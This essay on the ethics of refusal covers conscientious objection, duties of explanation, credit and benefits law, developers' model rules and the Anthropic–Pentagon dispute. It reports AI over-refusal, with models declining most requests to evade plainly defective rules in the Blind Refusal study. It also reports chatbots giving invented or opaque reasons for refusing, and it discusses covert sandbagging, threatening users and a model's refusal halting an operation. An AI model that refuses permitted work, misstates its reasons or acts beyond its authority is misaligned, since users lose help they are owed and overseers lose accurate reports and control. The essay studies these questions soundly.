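In practice, Savulescu and Brock may disagree less than this suggests. Savulescu allows objections where enough other doctors are willing to provide the care, and Brock assumes in his compromise that such colleagues are available. Both would be more tolerant of an objecting pharmacist in a large city than of the only pharmacist on an island.

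*Do not harm* defends some conscientious objectors by comparing two refusals. A doctor may refuse a treatment because it would harm the patient's health, and nobody thinks this conflicts with her profession. Another may refuse because she believes the treatment would harm someone else, and the paper argues that this can be compatible with her profession too. This counters the claim that conscientious objectors can never be good doctors, but we still need a way to decide which objections to accept.

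Robert Card thinks the legitimacy of a refusal depends on the objector's reasons. In *Reasonability and Conscientious Objection in Medicine* (2014), he argues that professionals who want an exemption must state their reasons and let others evaluate them. In *Reasons, reasonability and establishing conscientious objector status in medicine* (2016), he adds that an objection based on an empirical mistake does not deserve an exemption. A doctor who refuses to give a vaccine because she wrongly believes it causes infertility would fail this test, even if she is sincere. In his book *A New Theory of Conscientious Objection in Medicine*, Card bases his standard of reasonableness on Rawls's idea of public reason.

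It is hard to say how strict such a standard should be. McConnell (2020), in *Conscientious Objection in Health Care*, argues that Card describes the standard inconsistently. According to McConnell, the criteria Card uses most often would allow immoral objections, while requiring every objection to be justified by public reason would exclude too many. McConnell would use minimal professional standards instead. Żuradzki (2024), in *Conscientious Objection in Healthcare*, also wants someone to evaluate objectors' reasons, before or after the refusal, and would accept only moral reasons of sufficient importance.

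Writers also disagree about who has to prove what. Xavier Symons would accept a refusal unless the objector's colleagues or institution can show that it would cause undue harm. *Conscience at the End of Life* replies that this burdens vulnerable patients too heavily, and that professionals who refuse to do what their role requires owe people more than a statement that they believe the act is wrong.

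Brock's argument applies poorly to software. He tolerates refusals to protect the refuser's integrity, and a fingerprint terminal has no convictions. The people who build a language model do, but their company's policy affects everyone who uses the model, whereas a pharmacist who steps aside affects only her own customers. Card's test applies more easily, because we can ask whether a reason is true and whether others could accept it even if the refuser has no conscience. For example, a benefits office makes an empirical mistake if it rejects people because it believes that everyone's fingerprints stay readable.

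Savulescu's objection applies to some refusers more than others. The law tells a benefits office what it must provide, so its staff and suppliers have little right to add moral conditions of their own. A company that offers a chatbot usually has no such duty to help a user write a particular letter, so it has more freedom to refuse. The user may still reasonably complain that its reasons are bad.

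### When the rule itself is bad

Companies commonly train language models to decline requests for help breaking rules. Whether such help would be wrong depends partly on the rule. Suppose a city orders residents to sort their recycling into five categories, then takes all of it to the same landfill. Telling a resident how to avoid the sorting would help them break a rule, but it is hard to see what harm it would do.

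*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tests how models respond to requests for help breaking a rule. It defines "blind refusal" as refusing to help without regard to whether the rule deserves compliance. Four of its five families of cases describe a reason for not complying with the rule, and the fifth is a control.

| Family | Variants | What is wrong, with an example |
|---|---|---|
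| Illegitimate authority | 5 | Whoever made the rule had no right to. A flight attendant orders a passenger to delete photos that the airline allows. |
| Bad content | 6 | The rule is unjust or pointless. An employer bans red clothing for no reason. |
| Unfair application | 10 | The rule may be sound, but officials apply it badly. They fine one street vendor and ignore dozens of others who also lack permits. |
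| Justified exception | 13 | The rule is sound, but the circumstances are unusual. A flood cuts off the only public trail, so a hiker crosses a farm to reach her car before dark. |
| Control | 1 | Nothing. The rule is just and officials apply it fairly. |

They combined these families with 19 types of authority, including governments, armies, employers, landlords, families and clubs, and left out seven implausible combinations. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then wrote 1,290 requests in the style of ordinary people seeking help. Each request had to ask for help breaking the rule rather than complaining about it, since a model could easily agree to draft a complaint.

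Automated checks removed a case if a reader could not tell from the request whether the rule was defective, if a politically moderate person could plausibly defend the rule, or if the user's plan gave the model a separate reason to refuse, such as document forgery. Another check marked requests that called for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as knowledge about weapons or breaking into computers, but left them in. Two human reviewers each approved 98% of a sample of 200 finished cases.

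Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Some configurations differed only in whether the model reasoned at length before replying. GPT-5.4 then judged each response without being told which model wrote it. A response counted as help if it contained advice the user could act on. It counted as a refusal if the model declined outright, or if it offered only sympathy, general information or other options that left the user unable to do what she had asked about.

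The models refused 75.4% of 19,430 requests that involved a defective rule or a justified exception. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the control cases, so the quality of the rule made some difference. Dangerous knowledge explains only part of the pattern. The check flagged it in 57.4% of the cases about rules that did not deserve compliance, but the models still refused 59.6% of the time in the rest. They helped most often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) and least often when the user had a justified exception (22.7%).

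Models differed a great deal. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of requests about rules that did not deserve compliance, and longer reasoning did not make them more helpful. Grok-4 helped with 58.0%, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade sound rules. Pattison and colleagues do not count this as better judgment, since Grok-4 was more willing to help with everything. They rate Claude and Gemini highest, though no model often helped against bad rules while rarely helping against good ones.

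### Did the models see the problem?

The judge also found that the models considered the reasons for not complying with the rule in 57.5% of the relevant cases and in 56.5% of their refusals. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that a rule is questionable and decline anyway.

This conclusion is less secure than the refusal rate. Two people checked 200 of the judge's classifications. They agreed closely with the judge about whether a response helped, with scores of 0.89 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The scores were only 0.59 and 0.51 for whether a response had considered the defect, and the judge found that responses had done so more often than the people did, so the 57.5% is probably too high. That figure also includes responses that treated the rule's standing as an open question and then sided with the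 rule, so it does not measure how often a model agreed that the rule was bad.

Pattison and colleagues call a refusal blind only if the model declines without considering the defect. By the judge's count, 43.5% of the refusals ignored the defect, or about a third of all responses to these requests. The true share may be higher, because the judge was too ready to credit models with considering it. But the judge also found that about 70% of the unhelpful responses mentioned some harm apart from breaking the rule, such as a physical danger. Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high, though a refusal that rests on a real danger may be a good one.

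The cases have limits too. A language model wrote them, and they include only injustices that the checks rated as obvious, so we can learn little from the results about rules that reasonable people dispute. Some of the categories are also disputable. The definitions for justified exceptions include a driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work, and most people would want a model to refuse him. The checks may have removed requests like his, but the example suggests that some refusals in this family were not mistakes.

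### Stories that a model cannot check

In the study, the facts in each request settled whether the rule deserved compliance, but real users may lie about those facts. A tenant whose landlord changed the rules after she signed the lease might send the same message as a tenant who made this up. The model cannot inspect the lease, so it has to treat them alike. One could reply to Pattison and colleagues that a system in this position does better to follow rules than to judge them. Raz similarly argues that one has reason to defer to an authority when one would do worse by relying on one's own judgment.

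How good this reply is depends on what happens if the story is false. Suppose 80 of every 100 people who tell a certain story are telling the truth. If the model helps all of them, 80 avoid a bad rule and 20 get help breaking a good one. Refusing everyone is better only if wrongly helping someone is more than four times as bad as wrongly refusing someone. That is plausible when a user wants to disable a fire alarm that she says is faulty, because her neighbours could die if she is lying, but not when she wants to wear red to work.

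The reply is therefore stronger for the dangerous requests in the study than for the others, which the models still refused more than half the time. Instead of refusing when in doubt, a model could also tell the tenant what she may do if the landlord really did change the rules after she signed, and what she would risk if he did not.

Comparing the model with a person who defers to authority has another weakness. The landlord's rule binds the tenant, not the model. Even if she ought to obey it, the model needs its own reason not to help her, such as that helping would harm other people. A rule is some evidence of such harm, since many rules protect someone, but it is weak evidence when the user describes a rule that protects nobody.

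Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*, a newsletter article about the study, acknowledges that specifying in advance how models should respond is much harder than criticising their failures. It calls for models with "normative competence", meaning the ability to tell which expectations are appropriate. A model with this ability would give better refusals, but by Stone and Mittelstadt's argument, that would not entitle its developer to decide which rules millions of people can get help breaking. A developer cannot avoid this problem by having its model refuse every request to help break a rule, because the developer would then be siding with whoever made the rule.

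## What reasons a refuser owes, and to whom

A bank may have the right to decline a loan, and a good reason to do so, yet tell the applicant only that her application was declined. Whether it owes her more depends partly on what she wants from an explanation.

### Cause, rule and justification

Suppose a woman who earns $3,000 a month applies for a $2,000 loan. The bank's records show she already pays $1,260 a month towards other debts, and its software rejects her application. If she asks why, the bank could tell her what caused the rejection, what rule it applied, or why it has that rule.

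| What the bank explains | What it might tell her | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The cause of the result | "Our records show debt payments of $1,260 a month. At $1,200 or less, we would have approved you." | Find a mistake in the records, or pay off some debt and apply again. |
| The rule | "We do not lend to anyone who spends more than 40% of her income on debt." | Work out in advance whether she qualifies, and check whether the bank kept to its rule. |
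| The justification of the rule | "Borrowers above that limit miss far more payments." | Argue that the limit is too strict, to the bank or to a lawmaker. |

Suppose that $150 of the $1,260 is for a car loan she has already paid off. Her real payments are $1,110, or 37% of her income, so the bank should have approved her. She can spot the error at once if the bank tells her the cause, but if it tells her only the rule, she can work out only that something went wrong. The justification won't help her find the mistake, though she would need it to argue against the limit itself.

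The example is simple because the decision depended on one figure and a short rule. Lenders may instead use a score that software calculates from hundreds of details, in which case there may be no short rule to report.

A justification can also be sound but unrelated to how the refuser reached its decision. Perhaps the software counted the woman's postcode against her, and a manager noticed only afterwards that her debts were over the limit. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, calls this a "mere justification" and argues that it is not enough, because people need to know how those with power over them reached a decision and whether they had the authority to make it, as well as whether the outcome was acceptable.

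He adds that a good explanation gives its audience a justified understanding, not just the feeling of understanding. Whether an explanation is good therefore depends on who the audience is and what they want to do with it.

### What a refuser owes the public

Lazar thinks that people who use computers to refuse others owe an explanation primarily to the political community, and only secondarily to the person refused. His argument concerns high-stakes cases of governing, by which he means setting and enforcing an institution's rules. Those who govern must keep within limits and have authorisation from the people they govern. But citizens can't enforce those limits, or knowingly give and withdraw authorisation, if they can't tell how they are being governed. A reasonably competent citizen must therefore be able to find out whether those who govern her do so legitimately, so they must be able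 to explain their decisions.

Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 residents as litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter that she did not drop. She has no way of checking whether he is a constable. Lazar suggests that the constable's order gives her no reason to obey, and that the town has failed to give him any authority.

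The example is good evidence that people need to know who holds authority. It doesn't show that a constable must explain every order, but Lazar asks only that those in power be able to explain themselves when called on. He thinks it may be enough to explain a whole decision system rather than each decision. For the fingerprint terminals, a department might publish the minimum score, who chose it and how many entitled people it turns away. The woman with the worn fingertips would learn little about her own case, but voters could judge whether they accept such a system.

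Lazar thinks citizens should be able to learn which rules and evidence a system uses, and whether it would treat two people differently if they differed only in something irrelevant, such as race. They should also be able to learn whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result, and who made the choices behind it. They do not need to understand the model's mathematics.

Such explanations can reveal that a refuser has exceeded its authority. Governments typically protect online platforms from liability for pirated material that the platforms promptly block. Because blocking is the safer choice for platforms, their software predictably blocks too much. Lazar says the platforms are rewriting copyright law without authorisation, and that explanations are needed to reveal this.

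On his account, the public can have a complaint even when the person who was refused does not. If a terminal rejects an impostor under a rule that nobody had the right to adopt, the impostor probably wasn't denied anything he was owed, but other citizens have lost some control over who governs them and how.

One could object that experts can check a system on the public's behalf, as auditors do with government accounts that most citizens never read. An independent body could examine the department's terminals and publish a verdict. This seems compatible with Lazar's argument if citizens have good grounds for trusting the body, but the auditors would then get the detailed explanation and everyone else would get a short one.

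The argument also has limited reach. A small bank that declines one loan hardly governs the applicant, who can try elsewhere, but a company whose credit scores every lender uses comes much closer to governing them. Lazar applies the argument to language models too. When he wrote, a refusal by OpenAI's GPT-4 might have come from a content filter or from the model's original or later training, and its connection to the company's terms of service was obscure. He credited the developer Anthropic with publishing the principles it used to train its model Claude, although how Claude applied them remained unclear.

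### What a refuser owes the applicant

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a computer model to identify poorly performing teachers and used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the scores. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify "evaluating people by a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation because they have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is a set of abilities people need to live under rules they cannot escape: telling decision-makers what they think of a rule, planning their conduct to satisfy it, and challenging mistakes. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these things. Nobody tells him what crime he is accused of, so he cannot show his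 innocence and could not have avoided the charge.

Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh holds that a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing a burden that anyone could reasonably reject. She thinks a right to explanation passes this test in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute goods they need. A benefits office plainly qualifies. A lender may also qualify in a society where people need credit to get an education or carry out their plans.

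The explanation a person needs depends on what she will use it for. To comment on a rule or challenge a decision, she needs the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, she needs the rule and some general knowledge of what leads to the desired result, such as what makes people more likely to repay a loan. Vredenburgh does not think that people usually need the full history of the decision made about them.

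Her evidence is an Australian government program that sent notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits. Its software spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so the program wrongly accused many people with seasonal or insecure work of being overpaid. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing how the software had handled their particular file.

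But the Australians already knew what they had earned in each fortnight, so they were missing only the rule. The woman with the old car loan, however, hasn't seen the record that contains the mistake. When a refuser relies on such records, or on its own inferences about someone, that person needs to know what caused the refusal as well as the rule.

Vredenburgh also considers whether evidence that something is wrong would be enough for people. Kyle Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and they could not tell from a score alone that an employer had done anything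 objectionable. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

An explanation that is simple enough to use may not be accurate enough to include what matters. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers describe their rules in general terms and that people have free access to experts who can help them. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have called a caseworker, who would have told them which paper was missing or where they had forgotten to sign. Vredenburgh would rule out any system that distributes harms or entitlements and is too complex for people to learn how to satisfy its rules.

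### The case against a right to an explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They reject a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation. These correspond roughly to the cause of a result, the justification of a rule and the rule itself. They grant that explanations can serve important purposes. But according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a notice from MINT, a research group with which both are affiliated, they think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Each objection has some force against the bank's explanations.

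An explanation may be unnecessary because what the applicant wants is a correct decision. If an employee rechecked every declined application against up-to-date records, the bank would remove the old car loan and approve her, and she would never need to know about the error. This counts mainly against a right to know the cause. Without automatic rechecks, though, she has to decide whether to appeal, and it is hard to decide that without knowing why the bank refused her. (Vredenburgh makes this point, and concedes that an explanation is equally useless without an appeal.)

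The objection that explanations are unfeasible also applies to giving causes, and to giving rules when software has learned its own. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have good reason to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead. The objection doesn't apply to the justification for using a system. A bank that cannot say how its software weighs 300 details can still say why it uses the software and how well it predicts missed payments.

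Refusals are particularly hard to judge by their outcomes. A bank finds out when a borrower fails to repay, but it usually never learns that someone it refused would have repaid. Lazar makes a similar point in reply to people who would choose an unexplained medical treatment over a less effective one that doctors can explain. Trials can show that the unexplained treatment works, and patients generally have reason to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. But when a judge relies on software to keep a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. A bank could estimate how often it wrongly refuses people by lending to a random sample of those its software would reject, but otherwise its records will show only the loans it was wrong to make.

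An explanation is poorly targeted if it goes to someone who cannot use it. A single rejected applicant can't see that the bank turns down most people from her district, but a regulator can. This counts against relying on explanations to individuals, whichever of the three explanations the bank offers. It doesn't affect most of Lazar's argument, because he already directs the duty towards the public.

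Another objection, a practical one, is that giving reasons helps people evade a sound rule. If a bank announces that its fraud check examines withdrawals above $1,000, a thief will withdraw $990. Stating the cause of each refusal can be just as risky, since a thief who tries several amounts will soon discover the limit. The bank could instead give the justification, that it checks large withdrawals because thieves empty accounts, which reveals very little.

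People can adapt to a rule without evading it. An applicant who pays off debt to get under the 40% limit has become a safer borrower, which is what the bank wanted. Adapting becomes a problem when a rule relies on a sign of something rather than on the thing itself. In Vredenburgh's example, a ranking of universities treats recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, so a university can climb the ranking without making its students better off. She would tell people what produces the desired result, not which signs a system uses. This is good advice for universities, but it may not help an applicant whose bank considers only the signs.

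Secrecy about fraud checks is sometimes justified. But a bank can hide its limit from customers and still show it to a regulator or a court, so the need for secrecy is more a reason to restrict who receives an explanation than a reason to give none.

### What the law requires

European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Taylor notes that some scholars argued this did not guarantee a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, had rated her credit as too poor in an automated assessment.

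The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested the firm might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm believed the information included trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

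The judgment therefore covers the cause and the rule, but does not require the firm to defend the rule. The words "actually applied" also exclude justifications thought of afterwards.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. If a decision made using one of these systems significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she may ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect that July postponed the duties attached to these systems until December 2, 2027, so people may not be able to use the right much before then.

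In the United States, as Vredenburgh mentions, lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" or tell them that they may request those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. The regulation's official commentary also requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without explaining that she has lived at her address for too short a time.

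The woman with the old car loan might receive a notice with the reason "excessive obligations in relation to income". She would know where to look, but not that the bank recorded $1,260 or that its limit is 40%. If the figure came from a credit reporting agency, she can ask the agency for a free copy of her file and find the mistake there.

None of these laws requires a lender to justify its rule to the applicant. When US law does require a rule to be justified, it tends to require that the justification be given to the public before the rule is adopted. A federal agency, for example, generally has to publish the need for a proposed rule, its authority to make it and its reasons, and then invite comments. A private lender can change its limit without doing any of this.

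People refused by a chatbot have even less protection, because the European rules apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal to draft a letter will rarely have such effects, so the user gets whatever reason the company chooses to give.

### How people respond to explained refusals

An explanation may make people more willing to accept a refusal without making the refusal more legitimate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in the sociologists' sense, as a matter of what people believe, and cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them intelligibly. In that sense, a system that hides its reasons damages its own legitimacy however accurate it is. But if legitimacy is an entitlement, people's beliefs can be at most evidence of it.

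Experiments on AI refusals measure something narrower than either. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment, run in February 2026, in which 599 US adults each saw 18 general-knowledge questions with responses prepared in advance using two language models. Some responses were correct and others were plausible but false. Participants in one group saw no refusals, those in two groups saw two, and those in the other two groups saw four. In each pair of groups, one read only that the AI was unable to answer, while the other also read a reason, which was that it had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

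Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among 18 responses | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving reasons clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when refusals were more frequent, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Even explained refusals were unpopular. Participants preferred false answers to refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. They did not rate a system's other answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused, so they apparently did not take its refusals as a sign of care.

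The five groups did not differ significantly in their overall ratings of the system's competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Participants who were given reasons ended the session with a less negative view of AI refusals in general, but Nahar and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

Earlier experiments that they summarise had similar results. Wester and colleagues found that brief refusals without justification were especially frustrating. Zheng and colleagues found that people viewed refusals with explanations more favourably but still preferred a model that did what they asked.

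We can infer little from this about the benefits counter, because the participants had not chosen the questions and lost nothing when the AI failed to answer. They also rated their satisfaction, not whether the AI had any right to refuse. A claimant who needs her rent money might care far more about the reason than they did, or might hardly care about it if she still leaves with nothing.

People also disagree about what counts as a good reason. Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, had 22 creative writers try a chatbot that refused ordinary requests, such as outlining a story. Its messages could say that an AI lacked the ability, that it was inappropriate to ask an AI, or that the writer might try three other activities. Reactions varied with the stage of the work, the writers' beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. One of eight writers in a preliminary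 study said, "If I'm refused, I need a reasonable reason so that it's more acceptable." That seems fair, but the 22 writers' reactions suggest that no single reason would have struck them all as reasonable.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

In both studies, the reasons people read had not caused the refusals. Nahar and colleagues assigned reasons to prepared responses, and they warn against treating those reasons as reports of what went on inside a model. Qin and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to refuse, but it told one user that it lacked the human experience to construct an intricate story.

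The invented reasons in the larger study still made occasional refusals more satisfying. An operator could therefore win approval with reasons unrelated to its decisions. Its refusals would seem more legitimate without being so, and a survey of its users would not detect this. A false reason could even leave people worse off than no reason, since an applicant who believes it may spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

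Users of chatbots can seldom tell whether the reason given for a refusal is the real one. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a report and a magazine article about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot refused, citing "blocked content" without explaining who had blocked it or why, and gave a more detailed reason only after she asked further questions. Three other chatbots summarised the material. This is one user's experience, but it raises a general problem. If a separate filter stopped the request, the model that writes the explanation may have no record of why and can still produce a plausible reason, so a longer explanation is no more reliable than a short one.

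The same problem affects studies of what models write when they refuse. Pattison and colleagues found that models often discuss what is wrong with a rule and then decline to help break it, but this finding does not show what made them decline.

One way to test a stated reason is to remove the thing it mentions and ask again. If the bank says the car loan caused the refusal, it can delete the loan from a copy of her file and rerun the software. If the software still declines her, the reason was at best incomplete. El Touny reports what amounts to an accidental test of this kind. ChatGPT refused, on safety grounds, to answer a user's question about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan, then answered when the user rephrased it. If both versions asked for the same information, the danger of that information cannot be the whole explanation. It makes sense to expect the operator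 to do this testing, because it could run thousands of such tests, while the person refused can usually try only a few.

Some people reply that human officials also invent reasons after the fact. Lazar thinks this view of human reasoning is too gloomy, and that the reply misses what institutions have to explain. Even without perfect insight into her own mind, a benefits officer can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she had and whether she treated similar claimants alike.

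An operator that does not know exactly why its system refused a request can still truthfully tell the user whether a filter or the model stopped it, which of the operator's published policies apply to requests of that kind, and that it does not know the rest.

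## What limits a refusal must keep

When a bank's software detects a stolen card number, the bank has a good reason to block the payment and can easily explain it to the customer. But suppose the bank also closes her savings account, refuses her business for life, or offers to restore her card if she deletes a bad review. The stolen number justifies none of these, so she has a complaint even though the bank was right to block the payment.

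### Keeping to the subject

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court held that same-sex couples have a right to marry. Kim Davis, the elected clerk of Rowan County, Kentucky, objected on religious grounds. She stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone and told her deputies to do the same. A federal judge ordered her to resume and jailed her for contempt when she did not. Her deputies then issued licences, and the judge released her after five days in jail on condition that she not interfere with the deputies.

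A clerk may refuse a marriage licence in some cases, for instance when one of the couple is already married. Davis had the authority to decide whether a couple met the legal requirements, but not who should be able to marry. She was sincere, and everybody knew her reasons, but neither fact gave her more authority. She also refused on behalf of deputies who were willing to sign. If she had let them sign, she would have been like a doctor who refers a patient to a colleague. In 2016 Kentucky took clerks' names off the form, which met much of her objection without burdening the couples.

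A fingerprint terminal has even narrower grounds for refusal, since the department installed it to find out who is at the counter. Suppose the department links it to records of unpaid parking fines, so that it turns away people whose identity nobody doubts. If the benefit law doesn't make payment depend on parking fines, the terminal shouldn't refuse anyone over them, even if the fines are due and each rejection comes with an accurate explanation.

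Private companies have more freedom to choose what they will help with. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train its model Claude, gives the example of an airline that tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather. Anthropic wants Claude to follow this instruction, because the airline may not want to seem to be predicting delays. Businesses may limit the help Claude gives their users, but they may not turn it against them. Whatever a business's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with and direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

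### Refusing as leverage

In the 1980s James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace a bungalow on the California coast with a larger house, which required a permit. The state's Coastal Commission said the house would help block the view of the sea from the road. It would grant the permit only if the Nollans let the public walk across their strip of beach.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the Nollans in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion assumed that the commission could have refused the permit to protect the view. He thought it could also have demanded a spot on the property from which passers-by could see the ocean. But the path it demanded was for people already on the beach and would not help people on the road see the ocean. Without a connection between the condition and the reason for refusing a permit, Scalia wrote, the restriction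 was "an out-and-out plan of extortion". The state had to pay for the path if it wanted one.

A body entitled to refuse something may not be entitled to trade its consent for something unrelated. Making such a trade differs from declining to take part. A caterer who won't work at a party for a politician she despises is content if the host hires someone else. If she takes the booking and announces, an hour before the guests arrive, that she will serve only if the host cancels the politician's speech, she is using her refusal to control the party.

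Refusing in order to gain leverage isn't always wrong. Strikers withhold their work to get better pay, but they are bargaining over the terms of their own labour. A WTO member that withholds trade to make another member keep a treaty already has a ruling in its favour. A benefits office that held back payments until claimants stopped criticising the minister would have neither justification.

### What developers tell their models

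When Claude declines a request, Anthropic wants it to be a "transparent conscientious objector". It need not give its reasons, but it must make clear that it isn't helping, and it must not deliberately do poor work while implying that it's doing its best. A user who knows about a refusal can look for help elsewhere, but one who unknowingly receives weakened work probably won't. A covert refusal therefore gives the model more control over the result than an open one.

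Anthropic also tells Claude not to manipulate users against their interests, for example by issuing threats. This seems to rule out threatening to abandon a half-finished tax return unless the user gives money to charity.

If Claude discovers during a task that a business seems to be running a massive fraud, Anthropic generally prefers that it raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic steps on its own. There may be an innocent explanation Claude doesn't know, or someone may have staged the evidence to provoke it. Similarly, Claude's absolute prohibitions limit what it may do. It must never help anyone make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties, but these prohibitions don't require it to do whatever would prevent one. Refusing therefore never violates them, though Anthropic says unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe.

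OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, separates refusing from intervening more explicitly. Under the versions published in 2025, a model that appeals to moral principles beyond its instructions should go no further than refusing to take part in activities that actively cause harm. It should not intervene on its own initiative to prevent harm or to enforce law or morality.

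Both companies treat refusal as the mild option, and in a single conversation it usually is. But Anthropic also gives refusal a political purpose. People who seize power illegitimately have traditionally needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with such a seizure of power, even if Anthropic asks.

One soldier who won't fire on protesters is only declining to take part, but a single model that did the work of a thousand officials could halt a government programme by refusing. Citizens might want that during a coup. But a model's refusals have more effect as it takes over more of the government's work, so it matters more whether the model can tell an illegitimate power grab from a policy it has misunderstood.

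### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company's refusal to agree to a contract differs from its model's refusal to answer a request because people at the company decide whether to agree and can negotiate over it. In 2026 a refusal by Anthropic led to a long legal dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier model developer to deploy its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted Claude available for "all lawful use", without those two restrictions.

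The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the account of the negotiations in Anthropic's court petition. The department started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, then insisted that September that it be allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except the two.

The department saw the restrictions as a danger to its operations. On February 27, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that he would exclude Anthropic and accused the company of seeking "veto power" over the military's operational decisions. On March 3, he formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors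 from using them in work for the department.

A veto is a power to stop a decision that belongs to someone else. Anthropic would have had a veto if it could have reviewed each mission and called it off. Instead, it stated two general restrictions in advance, and they covered only its own product, so its position in the contract dispute looks more like declining to take part than a veto.

The word "veto" fits a refusal by the model better. If Claude declined a request in the middle of an operation, a commander might have no time to switch to another tool. The refusal could then stop the operation even if nobody at Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic's published rules for Claude don't show how likely this was, because the company wrote them for its general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit them.

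Defenders of the department can also argue that in a democracy, elected officials and the law should decide what the armed forces may do, and that nobody elected Anthropic. This is a good reason for a supplier not to control the department's other tools. It is less clearly a reason the supplier must provide its own product for every lawful purpose, since a company that sells trucks to an army need not agree to build it missiles. The case is harder when the army already depends on the product, because a new restriction could disrupt operations it planned in good faith.

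### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, first declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the judges saw the company's risk as mainly financial, while the government was managing procurement during an active conflict.

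On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, set aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under one of the statutes. That statute defines such a risk as one that "an adversary" will commit sabotage or subversion, and the court held that this did not cover a company enforcing contractual restrictions in good faith. Lin also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that she wrote that the government had wanted to "make a public example" of the company.

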